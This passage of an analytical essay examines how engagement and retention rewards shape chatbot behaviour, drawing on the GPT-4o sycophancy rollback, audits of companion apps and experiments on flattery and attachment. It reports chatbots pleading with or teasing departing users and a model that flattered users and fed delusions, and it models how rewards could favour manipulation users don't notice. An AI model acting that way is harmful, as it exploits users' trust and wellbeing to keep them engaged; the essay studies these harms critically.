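No source shows that a retention reward produced any of these messages. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the farewell replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. The replies may also come from the characters, many of which users create. A chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend, for example, may plead with the user to stay because jealous boyfriends in fiction do. The deletion message is an automatic pop-up, so a person probably wrote it.

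Two of the audit's results don't fit the idea that a reward for engagement was the main cause. Chai had been training on engagement signals for about two years by then, yet it had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five apps that sent any. The most common tactic, telling users they are leaving too soon, was also one of the least effective at prolonging conversations. If training had strongly favoured whatever kept people talking, we would expect more of the tactics that worked better, such as hints. But the other companies' rewards are not public, and the tactics may work differently on regular users, so neither result rules out that explanation.

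Transcripts alone can't show whether a companion chatbot was trained to prolong conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to study how companion apps respond to vulnerable users. This method infers the reward that would best explain a chatbot's observed replies. It could show that a companion behaves as if it were rewarded for longer conversations, but a developer's instruction to be clingy could produce the same replies. Investigators would need the company's training records to tell which was the cause.

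A reward like Chai's would favour messages that discourage leaving. If the chatbot answers a goodbye with "sleep well", the user normally leaves, and the continuation label is 0. If it hints at a secret and she asks what the secret is, the label is 1 when K is 1. When K is 2, she needs to send only one more message. A reward model trained on many such endings would learn to score hints above simple goodbyes. Selecting replies by this score would show users more of the hints that the chatbot already writes, and reinforcement learning would make it write them more often. The regeneration label would do little to prevent this, because a user who is leaving has little reason to ask for a different goodbye.

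A reward based only on return visits would not count the extra messages. It would favour a plea only if it brought people back, perhaps because they felt guilty or wanted to hear the secret. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether their participants would have returned.

A reward measured over a longer period could discourage manipulation that makes users want to leave. Suppose a companion chatbot earns one point per message, and a user sends 20 messages a day and has a 90% chance of returning the next day. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the lifetime value formula gives a total of 20 / 0.109, or about 183 points. If the chatbot says it will suffer without her, and this adds one message a day but lowers her chance of returning to 89%, the total falls to 21 / 0.1189, or about 177. A policy trained only on the current day's messages would learn to plead with her to stay, but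 one that planned over many days could learn not to.

The second policy would still have to link a user's departure to one sentence, among thousands, from weeks earlier. Kuaishou faced the same difficulty with its videos. The evidence that pleading drives people away is also indirect, because it comes from people who imagined using a fictional app.

A policy that learned this perfectly might still manipulate users. The hint that kept people talking longest did not make readers any more likely to say they would leave than a neutral reply did. That comparison may make the hint look better than it is, because the neutral reply in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now". But if a hint doesn't reduce later visits and adds three messages a day, the total in the example rises to 23 / 0.109, or about 211 points. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary of the talk, people respond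 less to curiosity when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. A reward with a long horizon would therefore discourage crude pleading but favour hints that users don't recognise as manipulation.

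## ChatGPT in April 2025: user approval in training, return rates in the release decision

People open a companion app for company, but many people first used ChatGPT as a better search engine, so their return visits seem more likely to mean that it was useful. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

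That post, published on 2 May, mainly explains the training and the review. In OpenAI's account, users' approval was part of the training reward. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds that the company used the rate at which users came back as a metric for choosing which version to release. Neither account says that OpenAI trained the model on return rates.

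### Thumbs up as a reward

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say in its post what the primary signal measures or how much weight any signal had.

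A small example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training compares a frank reply with a flattering one. The primary signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Thumbs data give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

where w is the weight on thumbs. One change raises w from 0 to 0.25. Another change, unrelated to thumbs, makes the primary signal slightly worse at spotting flattery, so that it gives the flattering reply 0.7.

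| Changes made | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Weaker primary signal only | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| Both | 0.725 | 0.750 |

The frank reply wins after either change alone, but the flattering one wins after both.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that the teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

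OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. For example, a man may press it because ChatGPT told him that a family quarrel was entirely his sister's fault. Like Kuaishou's questionnaire, the button records approval in the moment and does not record whether he comes back.

### How OpenAI chose HH

OpenAI began tracking return visits seriously in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to count how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial among colleagues used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure.

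For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested them on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The size of HH's lead is not public, and flattery may not explain all of it. Engineers had also been trying to improve the model's science, coding and memory, any of which could bring people back. OpenAI's post doesn't mention return rates, but the two accounts are compatible because the post lists "usage patterns" among the measures in its A/B tests, alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences.

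Later coverage has tended to merge user approval in training with return rates in the release decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the Times investigation, says that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. That fairly describes the release decision, but a reader could take it to mean that training rewarded interaction. The distinction affects the remedy, because return rates could still favour a flattering candidate at release if OpenAI removed thumbs data from training, and training could still produce flattering candidates if OpenAI ignored return rates.

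### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used for release specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

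The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but a model can pass those tests and still encourage somebody to quit a job in anger.

The A/B tests had the same weakness as Kuaishou's test of its questionnaire. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new reward had just trained the model to get more of the first and fewer of the second. Return rates were a separate signal, but users who enjoy flattery may well return more often.

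Averages also hide rare harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That would be 84 people in a test group of 120,000. If all 84 stopped using ChatGPT, the return rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a group that size. Some of the people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as badly affected instead used ChatGPT for hours every day.

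The A/B tests also failed to predict the public reaction. ChatGPT's most vocal users disliked HH at once. One mocked it by asking about a café that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot said the idea had potential. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that vocal users are not typical. Another is that people in a test see only their own conversations. A woman who is told that her novel is brilliant may take this as a considered opinion until she learns that the chatbot says the same about everyone else's. In that case, the test measured the approval of users who lacked the information to judge the praise.

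Expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model to do what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. According to the Times, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off, and three employees said it had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding, but the Times account suggests a clearer warning.

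OpenAI launched HH because of the positive signals from users who had tried it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' judgment. That seems right for HH, but it doesn't establish how much weight testers should have in general. If they feel that every new model is slightly off, their unease about this one is weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI could measure how reliable their objections are by recording them before each launch and checking how often later problems confirmed them.

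### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

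That version, GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman had described the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for many of these cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say whether return rates also contributed to the decision to release GG.

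In its post, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer new models first to volunteers for feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

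These changes allow OpenAI to block a release because of other evidence, even when the A/B tests are favourable. They don't commit OpenAI to removing thumbs data from the reward or return rates from the comparison, so it could still choose the candidate that brings the most people back from among those that pass the new checks. GPT-5 did improve on GPT-4o in at least one respect, as it was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking.

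### Is coming back a sign of usefulness?

OpenAI defends its attention to return rates in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It adds that subscriptions align its interests with those of users, who will pay if the product helps them.

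This argument has some merit, since people can leave a poor chatbot as easily as a poor video app. A return rate also has an advantage over screen time because it doesn't penalise quick answers. A user who fixes a spreadsheet in two minutes and comes back next week with another one counts as a success.

But the defence requires return rates to be a reliable sign of usefulness, which doesn't follow from the fact that useful products bring people back. HH is a counterexample, since employees say its users returned more often and OpenAI itself says HH's behaviour was unacceptable. The choice of period also matters, because a daily measure will count someone who seeks reassurance about the same worry every evening as a success, but not someone who needs help with a tax form once a year and gets it.

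The company still had strong commercial reasons to increase daily use. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could pursue that target through new features or advertising, without changing how the model talks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that the target became a training reward.

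A leaked Microsoft document states a goal more explicitly but gives no more detail about training. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* revealed an internal plan for Scout, an assistant that can act on a user's behalf, such as by sending emails. The first of the plan's three phases was "Make people addicted". The plan was to build skills and tools that would make people depend on Scout daily. According to the document, this was already happening by itself.

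Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that addiction was "absolutely a non goal" and that he wasn't sure who had written the document. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* pointed out that the document named two executives as authors, one of them Omar Shahine, who leads Scout. A spokesperson said that Microsoft wanted to give people time back rather than increase screen time. "Addicted" may have been casual jargon for finding a product indispensable, but the documents show that Shahine and Nadella described Scout's goal in opposite terms. They don't show what Microsoft rewards in training or how it compares versions of Scout.

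### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) says some of them wanted more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. On 13 February 2026, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, though developers could still use it through its programming interface.

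Usage influenced when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that Altman had promised in August to watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it. By early 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day, partly because OpenAI offered it only to paying users, and most users didn't pay. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times wrote of hundreds of millions of users, which would make the number several times larger.

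The protests are better evidence of what users wanted than a return rate, because people explained themselves. One wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. Some tried to rebuild the model on their own computers. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that isolated people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some would grieve its loss. Many of these users plainly approved of GPT-4o, but it is harder to say whether their approval was informed, since the attachment that made them defend the model may also have been an effect of using it.

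OpenAI has since tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. Its later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, let users choose a "friendly" style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. These settings give users more say than an A/B test because users choose them deliberately and can change them back. But the settings don't show whether users would prefer a chatbot that disagreed with them more often. In February 2026, Altman said that relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concern.

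### Selection that nobody intends

The audiobook service that chose among twenty policies could unintentionally favour a compulsive habit. The same can easily happen with language models, because changing one behaviour often changes others. Suppose a correction to how a model writes code also makes its replies warmer. If warmth brings people back, and the company releases an update only when the return rate does not fall, updates that add warmth will be released more often than those that remove it. Over many updates, the model will drift towards whatever makes people return.

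Natural selection works on random mutations in much the same way. Release testing also resembles REINFORCE, the training method Google used for its recommendations. When every reward is 1 or 0, REINFORCE changes the model after a success and leaves it alone after a failure, just as a release test keeps an update or discards it.

We can estimate the size of the effect in a simple case. Each month a company builds ten candidates from its current model, tests each on 120,000 users and releases the one with the highest daily return rate. The rate starts at 60%. Candidates differ at random in usefulness and in flattery, and each of these shifts the return rate by a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance adds an error of about 0.14 points. The measured rates therefore have a standard deviation of

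√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.2 points

The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to lead by about 0.31 points. Each component contributes in proportion to its variance, so a quarter of the lead comes from usefulness, a quarter from flattery and half from chance. The part due to chance disappears after release, but the other two accumulate because next month's candidates start from the winner. The table shows the average gains after twelve months, in percentage points of return rate.

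| Rule for choosing the winner | Gain from usefulness | Gain from flattery | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return rate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Highest return rate, when flattery varies twice as much | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Highest return rate after subtracting the effect of flattery | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Under the first rule, flattery ends the year about nine standard deviations above its starting level. A single choice among 120 candidates would have raised it by only about 1.3. If customers would, on reflection, welcome the extra usefulness as much as they would object to the extra flattery, their endorsement has not changed, although the return rate has risen steadily. The second row is more worrying, because making a model more agreeable may be easier than making it more useful. The third rule requires a measure of flattery, which OpenAI's release process lacked in April 2025.

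These figures probably exaggerate what selection has done so far. Accepting or rejecting an update provides at most one bit of information, and choosing one candidate in ten provides little more than three, whereas reinforcement learning can use ratings of a vast number of individual replies. The A/B test could favour HH only because training had already produced it. OpenAI also counted five major updates in GPT-4o's first year, and only a handful of candidates reached the A/B tests in April. With five candidates and five rounds, the gain from flattery falls from 0.9 points to 0.3. The calculation also assumes that more flattery always brings more people back, but the reaction to HH suggests that it eventually puts some users off.

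The effect will grow if companies run A/B tests more often, and OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025. This drift would be too gradual to notice in one release, so a company would have to run the same behaviour tests on every version. It could measure how often the model lets a user's mistake pass, avoids admitting that it doesn't know, or suggests another question after fully answering the first. It could also check whether the model encourages people to treat it as a friend, or recommends a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free. A tutor that explains less in each session so that the student has to return would be harder to detect, because the test would need to measure what the student learned.

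A rising score on these tests would not show whether training or selection was responsible. To separate the two, the company could also score the candidates it rejected. If the released versions were consistently more flattering than the rejected ones from the same month, the release decisions would be adding to the problem. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they never see the rejected versions.

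## Experiments on whether returning users endorse their use

OpenAI's defence of return rates and Kuaishou's reward for short gaps between visits both assume that people come back to what is good for them. A click takes a fraction of a second and often comes before the user has tried what she clicked on. Returning looks more like a considered choice, because she already knows what she got last time.

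The objection is that habit and impulse also bring people back. Many people open an app in a lift without deciding to. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) claims that behavioural signals in general disproportionately reflect fast, reactive choices. Two mathematical models make the dispute more precise. Both divide the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. They differ on when the impulsive self is in control.

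### Impulse that lengthens a visit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips or may wish the host would put them somewhere else, and the host can't tell which by seeing only how much the guest eats.

Their model works as follows for an audiobook subscriber who listens to short stories one after another. While she still wants to listen, each story is worth v to her on average, and it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. After each story, she still wants another with probability q. Once she has had enough, further stories are worth nothing to her. But each story also has a probability p of carrying her straight into the next one before she thinks about stopping. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness".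 On average,

stories per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the stories she wanted and the second covers the ones she heard because she didn't stop. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Version of the service | q | p | Stories per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
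| She stays interested for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Stories are harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Stories are harder still to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third versions both double the length of a visit, so session length alone can't distinguish them, even though one doubles the visit's value to her and the other halves it. If the company keeps raising p because visits keep getting longer, it reaches 0.8, where a visit is worth nothing to her. Beyond that, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever p is the only thing the company can change, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

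Moreishness isn't always bad, because it can come with quality. A better narrator might raise v from 3 to 4 and p from 0 to 0.5, which would raise the net value of a visit from 4 to 5. Session length can also be misleading when the listener isn't acting on impulse. If q is 0.8, v is 1.5 and p is 0, the listener hears five stories but gets a net value of only 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

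In the model, return visits are a much better indicator of benefit to the subscriber than session length. She decides whether to open the app after reflection, and acts on impulse only once she is listening. She has an accurate idea of what a visit will be worth, including the time she will waste, so she opens the app only if she expects to benefit.

Suppose the value of her alternatives varies evenly between 0 and 3 from one evening to the next. With q at 0.5 and p at 0, she opens the app every evening and hears two stories. With p at 0.67, a visit is worthwhile only on evenings when her alternative is worth less than 1.5. She opens the app half as often and hears four stories each time, so her total listening is unchanged, but the average value she gets per evening has halved. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people use a service as well as how long they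 stay.

A return in this model shows only that the subscriber expects some gain. If her alternatives never changed, she would come every evening whether a visit was worth 0.1 or 8. The model also depends heavily on her being in control when she opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge one exception, a video embedded on another site, which reaches the user before she can reflect and refuse. They leave habit formation to future work, so the model doesn't cover a policy that trains people to open the app without thinking.

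### Impulse that brings people back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, do let impulse cause return visits. The four researchers, all at Meta, nevertheless argue that returns can reveal what is useful to a person, because the pull of a gripping session fades sooner than the pull of a useful one. In their model, the rate at which a user opens the app at any moment is

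visit rate = base rate + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)]

The sum runs over her past sessions, and t is the time since each one. Each session directly triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness. These effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂ respectively, and the central assumption is that the impulse effect fades faster (b₁ > b₂).

Agarwal and colleagues set b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1 in most of their simulations. If time is measured in days, half of the impulsive visits come within about 4 hours and half of the useful ones within about 17 hours. The table compares two invented sessions.

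| Session | a₁ | a₂ | Visits triggered within six hours | Visits triggered after the first day | Visits triggered in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping but not very useful | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Useful but not very gripping | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Both sessions trigger the same number of visits, so a reward that counted returns would score them equally. Kuaishou's reward for short gaps would favour the gripping session, because its visits come sooner. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could increase its daily users by making every session gripping enough to bring people back. Their argument supports a reward for usefulness estimated from the timing of returns much more than it supports the retention rewards that companies use.

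Their main theorem is that, with enough data, the two effects can be separated by finding the values of a and b that make the observed visits most probable. One condition is that b₁ and b₂ differ. Another is that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Many real systems break the second condition. For example, the policy Adobe's researchers trained for banks used the time since a visitor's last visit.

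Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data generated from their own model. It recovered what the simulated user found useful, and recommendations based on that estimate achieved the highest possible utility. Recommendations based on engagement achieved only about half as much once gripping and useful content were even slightly opposed. When the researchers set b₁ equal to b₂, the method could not distinguish the two kinds of content. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app five times a day would need more than 500 years to produce that many, although the researchers suggest pooling data from similar users.

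The model leaves out long-term addiction, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that some people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They expect that, on average, return visits are a better guide than engagement, and cite earlier evidence that utility and long-term retention rise together. Whether they are right depends mostly on how long habits last, which can't be determined from equations.

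### Paying people to use social media less

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured whether people endorse their own use through a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. For three weeks, they paid some participants to spend less time on social media. They also gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use, but did not pay them to use it.

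People who had been paid to cut down on social media continued to use it less than the control group in the weeks after the payments stopped. This is causal evidence of habit, because if each day's use depended only on what the apps offered that day, use should have returned to normal when the payments ended. An effect that lasts for weeks also fits poorly with the assumption that impulse fades within hours, although some participants may have discovered that they preferred using the apps less.

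The limit-setting tool reduced social media use by about 16%. This effect is also causal, and the choice to set a limit is closer to endorsement than anything in an app's own records, because people make it in advance and are then subject to it. Allcott and his colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Unlike the 16% reduction, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions. It also covers time spent rather than visits, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from opening the apps and how much from staying on them too long.

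A retention reward would count the payments and the limits as harmful wherever they led people to open the apps less often. The results don't mean that people reject social media altogether, since more than two thirds of the time remains even on the researchers' estimate. Kleinberg and colleagues summarise this and an earlier experiment by saying that people induced to stay off social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that every return is a sign of value.

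Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preference in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each participant and the tweets the participant would have seen in reverse chronological order, then asked the participant about both sets. Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but not the political tweets it chose, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side and made participants feel worse about their political opponents.

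This comparison shows what the ranking selected for the same person at the same moment, but it doesn't measure the effect of using either feed for months. It treats stated preference for single tweets as a proxy for endorsement, which has the same weakness as Kuaishou's questionnaire about single videos. Milli and colleagues didn't test a retention reward either, but their results show why an average can mislead. A feed can please people slightly more overall while showing them political content they would rather not see, and a single return rate for the whole feed would combine the two effects.

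### A companion people like less and miss more

A company can change the character of the chatbot its users return to, whereas social media feeds offer mostly other people's posts. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in a controlled way in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. Theirs pushed the chatbot towards seeking a relationship with the user, through humour, claims of feelings, personal disclosures and shows of interest in the user. The researchers could strengthen the vector, or reverse it to make the chatbot cold and formal.

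The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to chatbots with one of five strengths of relationship-seeking. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomised whether the conversations were about emotional or political topics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100 unless noted.

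| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No clear change |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
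| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after the month |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured before and after the month |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant | Measured before and after the month |

The researchers assigned each person a chatbot at random, so the chatbots caused the differences. The results suggest that how much people want a companion can change separately from how much they like it. People enjoyed the warmer chatbots less over time, but they grew more attached to them and more interested in AI companionship. Participants also came to find the colder chatbots more engaging than they had at first.

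Participants followed a schedule, so the trial doesn't show who would have come back freely. The closest measure to retention is the intention to seek companionship. A reward based on it would favour warmer chatbots, but only up to a moderate dose, since the highest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to the dose with the strongest effects on attachment.

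Liking and wellbeing are the outcomes closest to endorsement here, and the evidence on wellbeing is fairly reassuring. The confidence interval for emotional health is −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out a large average harm or benefit. The warmer chatbots also improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, by about 2.5 points, though this effect faded too. A participant who enjoyed ten minutes a day with a chatbot and came to no harm might well endorse that use.

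People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, even though they had come to rely on the chatbot more. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation all month, the emotional group did no worse and the political group did better. This suggests that talking about feelings didn't help, rather than that it did harm, but the researchers didn't assign people at random between the two trials, so the comparison isn't causal.

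Sadness at the end of a conversation is the hardest measure to interpret. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and people are also sad to leave good friends. Kirk and colleagues point out, however, that in a healthy relationship the sense of connection usually deepens as the novelty wears off, whereas the participants' sense of connection weakened.

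The researchers also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. Both rose for 45% and fell for 18%, while 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person joins this last group for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional. These estimates are rougher than the averages because everyone had to go into one of the four groups, including people whose answers hardly changed, so some of the 23% are probably there by chance.

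Measuring for longer would correct only part of the problem. A company that compared chatbots on their first conversation would greatly overestimate how engaging people would find the warm chatbot a month later. Measuring at the end of the month would avoid this error, but the company would still find more demand for companionship among people who had used the warm chatbot.

### Flattery from a seemingly neutral adviser

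The GPT-4o episode suggested that users come back more often to a chatbot that flatters them, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of flattery in two randomised experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants gave most of their answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

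| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

Trust in the model also rose by 6% to 9%. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and again find that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship.

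The effects are causal, but participants only stated an intention to return, minutes after the conversation. The comparison in the second experiment may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the other chatbot had instructions to treat the person's behaviour as morally unacceptable, and some participants may have been avoiding harsh criticism rather than seeking flattery. Nobody had independently judged these real conflicts, and becoming less willing to apologise may not have harmed a participant who had done nothing wrong.

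Even so, the experiments show that users sometimes can't judge what a visit is worth to them, a condition that both mathematical models leave out. The listener with the short stories knows, on reflection, how much a visit is worth to her, but a person who asks for advice about a quarrel often can't tell whether the advice was good. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering model as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they did the critical one, so they wanted to return partly because they had misjudged the advice.

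The researchers told participants about the manipulation only after recording their answers, so their approval was uninformed and does not establish endorsement. Asking them again after this disclosure whether they wanted to use the model would have come closer to measuring endorsement. Cheng and colleagues suspect that preferences would shift once people could see the flattery, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

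### Heavy users and people who take advice

For their 2025 paper *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

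People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with others. The participants chose how much to use it, so this pattern doesn't show that heavier use caused these problems, and lonely people may simply have had more reason to talk. Either way, if a company rewarded return visits, its best-scoring customers would include a disproportionate number of people who were doing badly, and the company couldn't tell this from how often they visited.

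In the randomised parts of the trial, voice conversations seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. A company that checks only one of these outcomes could therefore mistake a trade-off for an improvement.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots. Their wellbeing did not improve, even though taking advice is a stronger sign of trust than opening an app.

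Anderson and colleagues conclude that companies should offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, using delayed outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. They did not test this proposal, and nobody yet knows whether users would choose such a mode or stay with it. They also point out a problem that the other studies mostly miss, that retention targets reward continued use even when the person would be better off with less.

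### When a return is good evidence

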